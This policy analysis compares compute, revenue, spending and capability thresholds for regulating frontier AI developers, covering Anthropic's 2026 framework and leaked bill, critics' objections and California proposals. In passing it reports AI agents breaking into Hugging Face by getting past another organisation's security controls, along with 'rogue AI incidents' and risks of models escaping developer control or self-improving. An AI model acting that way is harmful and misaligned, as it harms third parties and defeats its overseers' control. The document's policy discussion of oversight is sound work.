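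Large companies may also lobby for a higher threshold, as banks did after the financial crisis. In 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks argued that the threshold covered banks too small to threaten the financial system, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, failed in March 2023 with about $210 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve also blamed the bank's managers and weak supervision, so the higher threshold was at most part of the cause.

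In AI, the largest companies would gain the most from raising the threshold now, because an American threshold of 10^27 operations would exempt every model whose training compute is known. But Anthropic, a large developer, has asked for a lower threshold.

By the time many startups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, the leaders will probably be using far more than 10^27. Raising the threshold just enough to exempt those startups would then not help the leaders. In the 1990s, small computer exporters benefited when large ones lobbied for a change they both needed, but AI startups may have to campaign for a higher threshold on their own.

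## Why do some want a lower US threshold, and who objects?

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that American AI rules start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, but only for large companies. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized it because he thought it would spread to startups. AI safety advocates criticized it because they thought it was too weak to stop a dangerous model. By then, the Hugging Face break-in had led OpenAI and California's governor to seek stronger state rules.

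### The June proposal and its size condition

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposal in the *Advanced AI Framework*, a list of policies written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

1. It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

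A company that doesn't meet the size condition is exempt from the rules, however much compute it uses. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation, but the framework doesn't index the $1 billion figure, which would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years of 3 percent inflation.

In an earlier outline, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested a size condition of around $100 million in yearly revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. The new revenue figure is five times higher, so on that measure Anthropic now wants to exempt more companies.

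A company that met both conditions would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator and run a security programme. The government would also gain some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. There is no lighter tier for smaller developers. These invented companies show how the scope differs from California's:

| Company | Largest training run | California SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
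|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and $60 million in AI research spending | 3 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and $300 million in AI research spending | 1.5 × 10^26 | Light duties | No duties |
| Software company with $800 million in AI revenue | 2 × 10^25 | No duties | All duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $1.5 billion in AI research spending | 5 × 10^25 | No duties | All duties |
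| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue, little of it from AI, and $400 million in AI research spending | 2 × 10^26 | All duties | No duties |

The proposal would add well-funded AI companies with medium-sized models but release the second startup and the retailer. If any of the five offered its model in Europe, the EU would already presume that the model poses systemic risk.

Under Anthropic's proposal, whether a company is covered would depend more often on its size than on its compute. A company with $500 million in AI revenue can rent the chips for a 10^25-operation training run for about $14 million, less than 3 percent of that revenue, while a 10^26 run would take 28 percent. Nearly every company that passes the revenue test can therefore afford to cross the lower compute threshold, which would mainly exclude companies that choose not to train large models.

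Two gaps in the wording could matter to companies that adapt other people's models. The framework doesn't define AI-derived revenue, so if a software firm added an AI assistant to an existing product, it's unclear how much of the subscription revenue would count. It's also unclear whether a company "develops" a 10^25 model when it fine-tunes one that somebody else trained. If enough of that revenue counted, and fine-tuning counted as development, a large software firm that had never trained a model from scratch could be subject to all of the framework's duties.

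Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but leaves open whether the agency could change them itself. It says the criteria may need to change if dangerous models come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

### What OpenAI asked for after the break-in

The Hugging Face break-in came the month after Anthropic published its framework. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the break-in, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. On 21 August, the company asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

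OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while they were still being trained or evaluated. It proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition fits the break-in much better than SB 53's tests of death, injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

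None of these requests would lower the compute threshold. A startup with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay outside the law, while companies above 10^26 would have more to monitor and report.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and notes that it revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

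### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger before it could block a model. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

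Press coverage focused on this blocking power and the bill's effect on state laws, much more than on which companies it would cover. The size condition probably carried over from June. In addition to the spokesperson's statement, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language.

If it did carry over, the bill could leave the smallest frontier developers with fewer rules. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill would override frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A startup with a model trained with 10^26 operations would then lose its light state duties and be too small for the federal ones.

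### Sacks's objection

Sacks responded the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

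Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute in leading models, so the threshold would cover developers of much less capable systems. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so rich laboratories can absorb it more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. The rules might therefore protect the incumbents that had asked for them.

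The comparison with leading models is right for the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than ten times the compute of the 10^25 threshold, so a threshold far below the largest run can still be fairly close to some of the most capable models.

The prediction about Silicon Valley doesn't fit the June text, because cheaper computing would not bring in a company that fails the size condition. A startup that trained a 10^25 FLOP model for $2 million in the 2030s would still have no duties. The rules could cover more companies as AI revenue grows, and the software company in the table is a realistic example, but a firm with $800 million in AI revenue is no longer an ordinary startup.

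The published counts also point to a fairly small group. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, names only five companies that meet the June conditions today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That looks slightly low, and adding Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei would make eight. All three were on Epoch AI's 2025 list of developers above 10^25. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million from AI, if chip sales count. ByteDance and Huawei are probably large enough too, though the effect on them would depend on an American law's reach abroad.

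A lower threshold would bring in many more models than companies. On Epoch's list, it would raise the count from one or two models to 33. Under the April 2025 forecast, it would roughly double the count at the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. These counts include some models that the size condition would exclude.

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is sound in general but weaker against a proposal that exempts small companies. The Future Society estimated a cost of €980,000 for a 10^25 model under a draft of the EU rules, which is about 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's proposal could cost much more because it includes a security programme and regular outside evaluations. Even at ten times that estimate, the cost would be about 2 percent of the same revenue.

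The proposal could still favour the largest companies over their nearest challengers. 陈 argues that established companies can adapt at the lowest cost, while later entrants would face extremely high costs to enter the market. The article also acknowledges that most model startups and ordinary application companies are outside the rules for now. The entrant most at risk is therefore a laboratory that spends a little over $1 billion a year on research and has little revenue, because it would have the same duties as a far richer rival.

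Sacks's objection applies more to the EU AI Act than to Anthropic's proposal. The EU applies its systemic-risk duties at 10^25 FLOP regardless of the developer's size, so a startup with a small budget does have the problem Sacks described. Startups in the United States would have the same problem if Congress adopted Anthropic's compute figure without its condition on developer size.

### Would the lower threshold hurt Anthropic more than its rivals?

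In a December disclosure about training compute, Sam McCandlish also responded to the suspicion of self-interest by saying that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

A lower threshold would plausibly affect Anthropic more than xAI. Grok-3 and Grok 4 are already above 10^26 operations, so nothing would change for them, while many Claude models would come into scope for the first time. But a company with no model above 10^26 would be affected more than Anthropic. Nvidia's largest model on Epoch's 2025 list used 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If that is still its largest, Nvidia would go from no duties to all of them, whereas Anthropic probably already has to follow SB 53's rules for large developers because of its biggest models.

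The June framework would also spare Anthropic some paperwork. It requires a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) only when a new model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards. A small Claude model above 10^25 might not need one. Outsiders can't check McCandlish's claim about "most" competitors without training figures for Google's and Meta's recent models.

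### The advocates who found the bill too weak

The safety advocates' complaints differed from Sacks's. Cimino counted four main criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold. They concerned the override of state law, the procedure for blocking a model, the level of harm required and how to update the rules. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them with replies.

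Hashim compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would require licences for outside evaluators. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let the laboratories pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". A company might then be covered by the law and still face an undemanding audit.

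The procedure for blocking a model drew the angriest response. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

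Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that the government never could. Anthropic had taken the required level of harm from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit that level. Mowshowitz found this inadequate because some AI accidents can't be undone, and thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

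Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which Cimino admitted was "not precise enough". Hashim also praised the draft's security rules and said its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

One of Hashim's criticisms is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Stronger federal rules would therefore need another act of Congress. That is a serious defect for someone who expects AI to change quickly, but it protects startups that worry about rules expanding without a vote.

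### California's November report

On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom ordered in September. Its main proposals were independent oversight, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

The Governor of California appears to go much further than Anthropic, announcing "baseline standards for all AI developers" and writing that the state should set standards that "all AI companies must follow". The same passage calls for independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Taken literally, that would cover a three-person startup as well as OpenAI, with no compute threshold to exempt the startup.

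Comments from people who welcomed the report suggest a narrower plan. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agrees that a company with significant research spending should count as a "large frontier developer" regardless of its revenue. That change would make little sense if every AI company had the same duties. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, praised the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws". The governor's list of proposals doesn't include a change to the 10^26 threshold or an exemption for small companies.

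The spending test would close a gap in SB 53. Under that law, a laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research, but has almost no revenue, has the same light duties as a small startup.

The effect on startups would depend on how much spending counts as significant. The chips for one 10^26 training run already cost about $140 million. If the Legislature set the minimum at $100 million, every company that had just trained a frontier model would count as large, and the light tier would nearly disappear. At $1 billion, most startups would keep their light duties.

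Bullock also noted that the report left the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers. If developers had to pay, small ones would face the kind of fixed cost Sacks warned about.

### Incidents and the compute line

To lower the threshold, Anthropic needs Congress to pass its bill, and the California agency needs the Legislature to act on its recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to "move quickly with the Legislature" from January. AVERI wanted faster action and urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers, but those powers don't include changing who SB 53 covers. The efforts between June and December were therefore an attempt to expand the rules through ordinary lawmaking.

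Ordinary laws could, however, give officials powers that they can later use without another vote. The proposals in California's report would let the state set safety standards and order shutdowns. On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would cap the computing power large frontier developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every three months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes the bill's targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories. Either plan would let officials impose heavier duties on companies already covered, but that would not extend the rules to smaller ones.

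A federal law might still limit what states can do. In November, Representative Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as having a "federal floor", which would normally let states set stricter rules. The July version would have stopped states from adding obligations in several areas.

The July break-in did little to change the compute threshold. Anthropic had already proposed 10^25, and OpenAI responded to the break-in by asking for monitoring during training and a wider definition of incidents. Those changes follow directly from what went wrong, because the agents belonged to one of the largest developers and SB 53's definitions didn't fit their behaviour. McCandlish did link the break-in to the 10^26 threshold, but not until nearly five months later.

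The incident had a clearer effect on how strict people thought the rules should be. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become serious, documented concerns a year later. Hashim similarly argued that after a summer of rogue AI incidents, a federal bill should be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had drafted before those incidents. Pressure to cover small developers would probably require a different kind of incident, in which a company below the threshold built a model that did serious harm.

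## Which designs would keep a threshold from spreading?

Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt companies below a certain size. Other proposals would let the threshold rise with the largest training runs, replace compute with revenue or research spending, name a fixed number of companies, or restrict what officials may change. A good design would leave small developers out in 2030, catch dangerous models, and be hard for companies or officials to manipulate, but none of these proposals does all three.

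A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, with no condition on developer size, is likely to spread to smaller developers. By 2030, the chips for a training run that large should cost $36 million to $49 million, and Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 notable models will exceed the threshold by then.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold can be a fraction of the largest training run to date. Suppose that run is 10^27 operations in 2026, about the published figure for GPT-6 Astra, and grows fourfold a year. If the law sets the threshold at one tenth of it, then in 2028

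threshold = 0.1 × 10^27 × 4^2 = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

| Year | Largest run | Threshold | Cost of chips for a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $140 million |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | $1.1 to $1.3 billion |
| 2030 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^28 | $9 to $12 billion |

The costs are based on the assumption that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. To reach the threshold, a developer always has to spend about a tenth of what the leader spends on its largest run, so cheaper chips alone never push any developer over it. If the leader's budget stopped growing, the cost of reaching the threshold would stay the same.

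*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. For fixed thresholds, it forecasts that the number of new models covered would rise each year.

The count is stable because of how developers divide up their computing. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute for each year's released models, then split it among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. If that pattern holds exactly, the count is roughly

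models within a factor of ten ≈ 2.3 ÷ largest run's share of the year's training compute

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If the largest run takes 15 percent of the compute, about 15 models are in scope. If it takes 50 percent there are about 5, and if it takes 5 percent there are 46. The total amount of compute drops out of the formula, so the industry can grow a hundredfold without adding a single model. More competition near the frontier does add models, and Kumar and Manning expect more of it.

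The drawback is that a relative threshold exempts models that would have caused alarm two years earlier. A model trained in 2028 with 1.5 × 10^27 operations, for example, might fall just below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, matching that model with 2026 methods would take 1.2 × 10^28 operations, twelve times as many as the largest run of 2026 used. Its developer would have no duties, even if the model had an ability, such as helping with biological weapons, that stays dangerous after it becomes common.

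### The largest run is a secret

A relative threshold also depends on a number that companies keep private. A regulator who used Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4 would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, while one who used the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra would set it at 10^26. A company with a model at 7 × 10^25 would have full duties under the first threshold and none under the second. Google's largest training run could change the threshold again.

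The developer with the largest training run could also manipulate the threshold by misreporting how much compute the run used. Understating the figure would lower the threshold and bring competitors under the rules. Overstating it would exempt competitors, and possibly the developer's own smaller models.

If the threshold is set relative to the leading developer's training compute, the leader might not have to lie to raise it, because the rules for counting compute are unsettled. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists several questions that a law would have to settle. Developers often restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, and it's unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. Some models may eventually keep learning after release, in which case nearly all the computing that serves customers might count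 as training. A company's answers affect only its own models under a fixed threshold, but under a relative one, a leader that raised its count from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 operations by including restarts and discarded experiments would double the threshold for everybody.

A law could require developers to report their training compute confidentially to the regulator, backed by audits. But if the regulator published a threshold set at exactly one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten and learn how much compute the leader used. Rounding the threshold, or basing it on the average of several companies' largest runs, would hide that figure better. The law would also have to fix the threshold for each run on the day the run starts, because a developer can't plan for a threshold that a competitor's larger run may change halfway through.

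### Indexing without secret data

A legislature could avoid relying on secret data by writing the threshold's growth rate into the law, but forecasts of growth can be wrong. Suppose lawmakers had set the threshold in February 2025 at a tenth of Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations and made it grow 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario. The threshold would now be about 7.5 × 10^26 operations. Of the models with published estimates, only GPT-6 Astra would exceed it, and Grok 4 would be exempt.

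Rental prices for chips are a more reliable index because they are public. A threshold set at the amount of compute $140 million can rent would rise from 10^26 operations today to about 3 or 4 × 10^26 in 2030. Because it would rise far more slowly than the size of the largest runs, it would exempt fewer dangerous models than a relative threshold, and a startup would still be covered only if it spent $140 million on a single run. But it would miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve, and cloud companies that also train models would have some influence over the price.

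Cost is harder to measure when several companies contribute to a model. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, describe a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on reasoning examples from its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. A law that counts only the final run would miss nearly all of that investment, but counting everything could make a startup responsible for money that Meta spent.

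### Revenue minimums

Appenzeller and Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that thresholds on training compute or cost are a poor way to distinguish small developers from large ones, because a startup has to build expensive models to compete. A company with substantial revenue, by contrast, has already found customers and can pay for lawyers and auditors. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in sparing them compliance costs.

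Appenzeller and Perault also point out that technical thresholds quickly go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were larger than that. Appenzeller and Perault doubt a regulator could update such numbers fast enough. Export controls on computers are a partial counterexample, since presidents raised one limit five times in thirty months.

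The size of the minimum matters. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal for exempting developers from some duties only if they earned less than $5 million, since many startups earn more. They mention two possible models, a Texas proposal with a $100 billion minimum and a federal bill on online platforms with a $550 billion cutoff. But a revenue minimum of $550 billion would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic, which would defeat the purpose of a law on frontier AI.

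Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company is building. A laboratory can train a frontier model with billions from investors before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with billions in revenue might train only a small model to predict demand. California's compute threshold excludes the supermarket chain, but the laboratory still avoids the heavier duties because its revenue is too low.

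A threshold that combines revenue and compute would still spread, but only among large companies. By 2030 the chips for a 10^26-operation training run should cost only $35 million to $50 million, or 7 to 10 percent of the $500 million revenue minimum. Many banks, retailers and manufacturers could afford that if they had a reason to train such a model. A startup with $20 million in revenue would stay out of the upper tier however cheap the chips became. A laboratory could stay below the revenue minimum on paper by delaying sales of its product or licensing it to a partner that collects the revenue.

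### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rules on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a carmaker could spend $2 billion on self-driving software without being covered. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and they mention variants that count only spending on compute or combine spending with a compute threshold.

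Here is how the main options treat the laboratory and the supermarket chain:

| Condition | Laboratory: no revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending, largest run 2 × 10^26 | Supermarket chain: $20 billion in revenue, $80 million in AI research spending, largest run 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million and a run above 10^26 | Exempt from the heavier duties | Exempt |
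| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Exempt |

A spending condition gives a more sensible result for both. It would also cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations, if the duties applied to all of a covered company's models. Nobody would need to know how much compute went into the model behind the Hugging Face break-in to decide whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the rules to cover risks that don't depend on any one model, such as the theft of a powerful algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

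They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models do. That is probably true, but AI budgets are also growing quickly. A company that spends $100 million this year and triples its budget annually will pass $1 billion in a little over two years. By then it will have the money for a compliance department, unlike a startup that crosses a compute threshold because chips got cheaper.

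A developer might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the tests of common control in banking regulation. They also think evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier companies, by their estimate five to ten in the United States. Disputes over what counts as research seem harder to avoid. A company with a budget of $1.1 billion could try to classify a tenth of it as product development or customer service.

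The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for large developers might then be inadequate, and admit that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a few smaller firms had a particular dangerous ability, separate rules could cover them. If many had it, governments might consider restricting who can own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan most clearly support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of these models.

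### Naming the fastest laboratories

California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, state senator Josh Becker's bill to cap computing power for self-improving AI, could limit its scope more directly. According to Focal News, Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but didn't specify which five. The bill would also require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work and building more capable systems, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

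A law that named five companies would prevent passive expansion completely, since it would still cover only those five in 2030. But Data Governance Signal, summarising Becker's press release, describes the covered companies as "large frontier AI developers". If the final text uses that term as SB 53 does, it will cover every company above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, however many there are.

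If the limit of five is real, which companies it covers depends heavily on how the state measures speed. A laboratory whose largest run goes from 10^24 to 10^25 operations in a year has grown tenfold, while one that goes from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 has only doubled. Ranking by growth could put a startup among the five and leave out a leader. Ranking by largest run would put xAI above Anthropic, and ranking by capability might reverse them.

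The company in sixth place would have no duties under the act, even if its models were only a month behind. It might attract customers and researchers from the five companies the state had slowed down. A company near the boundary could delay a release until after the ranking. An official with discretion over the list could use it to punish or protect a company.

The duties of companies on the list could become considerably heavier. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office could restrict the use of AI to automate research, delay internal use of new models and require companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to reducing risks. The office could act when progress threatened security or developers' control of their systems. It would first need certain regulatory findings and,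 according to Data Governance Signal, a review of less burdensome options. These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but meeting them would take time in an emergency.

Other Californian proposals, including Governor Newsom's November recommendations, are broader. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that another bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies. A developer excluded by a narrow definition in one bill may therefore still be covered by another proposal.

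### A federal definition based on capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, define frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. A single definition would also help keep state laws from diverging.

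This design could cover a dangerous model however its developer built it. Companies can shrink a large model by removing parts of it or storing its parameters less precisely, and the smaller version keeps much of the original's ability. A compute threshold may miss the smaller version, but a capability test would catch it if it kept the dangerous ability.

The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to track dangerous capabilities and to cover relatively few models, but these aims conflict over time. Today the definition can do both because only a few models have dangerous capabilities. But if the cost of a given capability keeps falling fourfold a year, one that costs $140 million in chips today will cost about $550,000 in 2030, and hundreds of developers could have it. CAISI would then have to regulate all of them, or narrow the definition and exempt models that are as dangerous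 as before.

CAISI would need staff who could test the newest models, and most people with that experience work for the companies that make them. Consulting those companies would let them argue for tests that their own models would pass or their competitors' models would fail. A startup would probably have fewer people to send to the meetings.

Congress would have to make CAISI's authority explicit. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the doctrine in relation to such definitions. A vague instruction to keep the definition current might not authorize CAISI to extend it to hundreds of companies.

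### Limits on the power to revise

If officials can adjust a threshold, they might later extend it to small developers. Legislatures can limit this power in several ways, but each limit can delay the response to a real danger. Suppose a startup releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, below the law's threshold of 10^26, and testers find that it gives effective help with making a biological weapon.

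If officials may raise the threshold but not lower it, as under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to pass a new law before they could lower it to cover the startup. The startup could still come under the rules if computing gets cheaper and officials don't raise the threshold.

If changes to a threshold require legislative approval, lawmakers could still lower it. The delay could be long, because the Senate bill sets no deadline for Congress to vote on the Energy Secretary's proposals, and large companies could lobby against the change in the meantime. A legislature could set a deadline for the vote, or let the change take effect unless lawmakers object, as the EU does. The European process normally takes three to six months, which is still slow if the model is already public.

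An expiry date would let officials lower the threshold before the legislature approved the change. The lower threshold could, for example, last a year and then return to 10^26 unless the legislature confirmed it. This would stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent just because nobody got around to repealing it. But the safeguards would also lapse if legislators were deadlocked, and a developer with a risky model could wait for the year to end before releasing it.

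Scheduled reviews mainly guard against neglect. The FRONTIER Act would require one at least every two years, but in that time the largest run in the worked example grows 16-fold, and the compute needed for a given ability falls eightfold. Officials could start a review early, but a busy agency that finished one in January 2029 might wait until January 2031 to look at the threshold again. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay but give lobbyists more chances to influence the threshold.

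A right to rebut helps a small developer whose model crosses the threshold without being dangerous. Under the EU's Article 52, the duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. Suspending the duties during the review would help startups more, but it could leave a dangerous model without safeguards and give its developer a reason to prolong the review. Reviews also take staff time. If half of the 165 models projected to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 led to a request, and each request took one official a month, the reviews would take nearly seven years of staff time.

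Officials may also need to replace the measure itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommended letting policymakers revise or replace metrics as well as update the numbers. An agency that has the power to change only a number can't do this. Changing the unit used in the export controls on computers took more than ten years.

A size condition would make some of these restrictions unnecessary. If the law exempted companies below a certain level of research spending, officials could lower the compute threshold quickly without affecting startups. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 put a similar limit on the Attorney General. A law with this exemption still wouldn't cover the startup with the dangerous model in 2029. A separate power to designate individual models, as in the EU, would let officials cover such a model without affecting other small developers. The startup would need a quick way to appeal,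 because a designation could cost it more than it could afford.

The table compares the designs, assuming that prices and training runs keep changing at the rates used above.

| Design | Who is covered in 2030 | Dangerous models it could miss | Who could abuse the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26, no size condition | Anyone with $36 to $49 million for chips | Efficient models below 10^26 | Nobody, since the number never changes |
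| One tenth of the largest run | Perhaps 15 new models a year, if the forecast holds beyond 2028 | Models that have fallen behind but are still dangerous | The company with the largest run |
| Indexed to chip prices | Anyone who spends $140 million on a run | Efficient or distilled models | Cloud companies, slightly |
| 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Large companies that train large models | Those of rich laboratories with no revenue | Companies that delay or shift revenue |
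| $1 billion in research spending | Companies with very large AI budgets | Those of smaller firms | Companies that relabel or divide spending |
| Five fastest laboratories | Five companies | Those of the sixth company | Whoever compiles the ranking, and companies near the boundary |
| Federal capability definition | A few developers or hundreds, depending on the definition | Those that testers underestimate, or that an update releases | Companies that influence the tests |
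| Power to raise only | Depends on whether officials keep raising the threshold | Any below the number in the statute | Large companies that lobby for increases |
| Legislative approval | Whoever the legislature last agreed to cover | New dangers while a vote is pending | Companies that lobby to block a vote |
| Expiry date on a lower threshold | Fewer, unless the legislature renews it | Those released after it lapses | Developers that wait it out |
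| Scheduled review | Depends on the latest review | Dangers that appear between reviews | Lobbyists at each review |
| Right to rebut | Those above the threshold that don't win an exemption | Those wrongly exempted, or unregulated during a review | Developers that prolong their cases |
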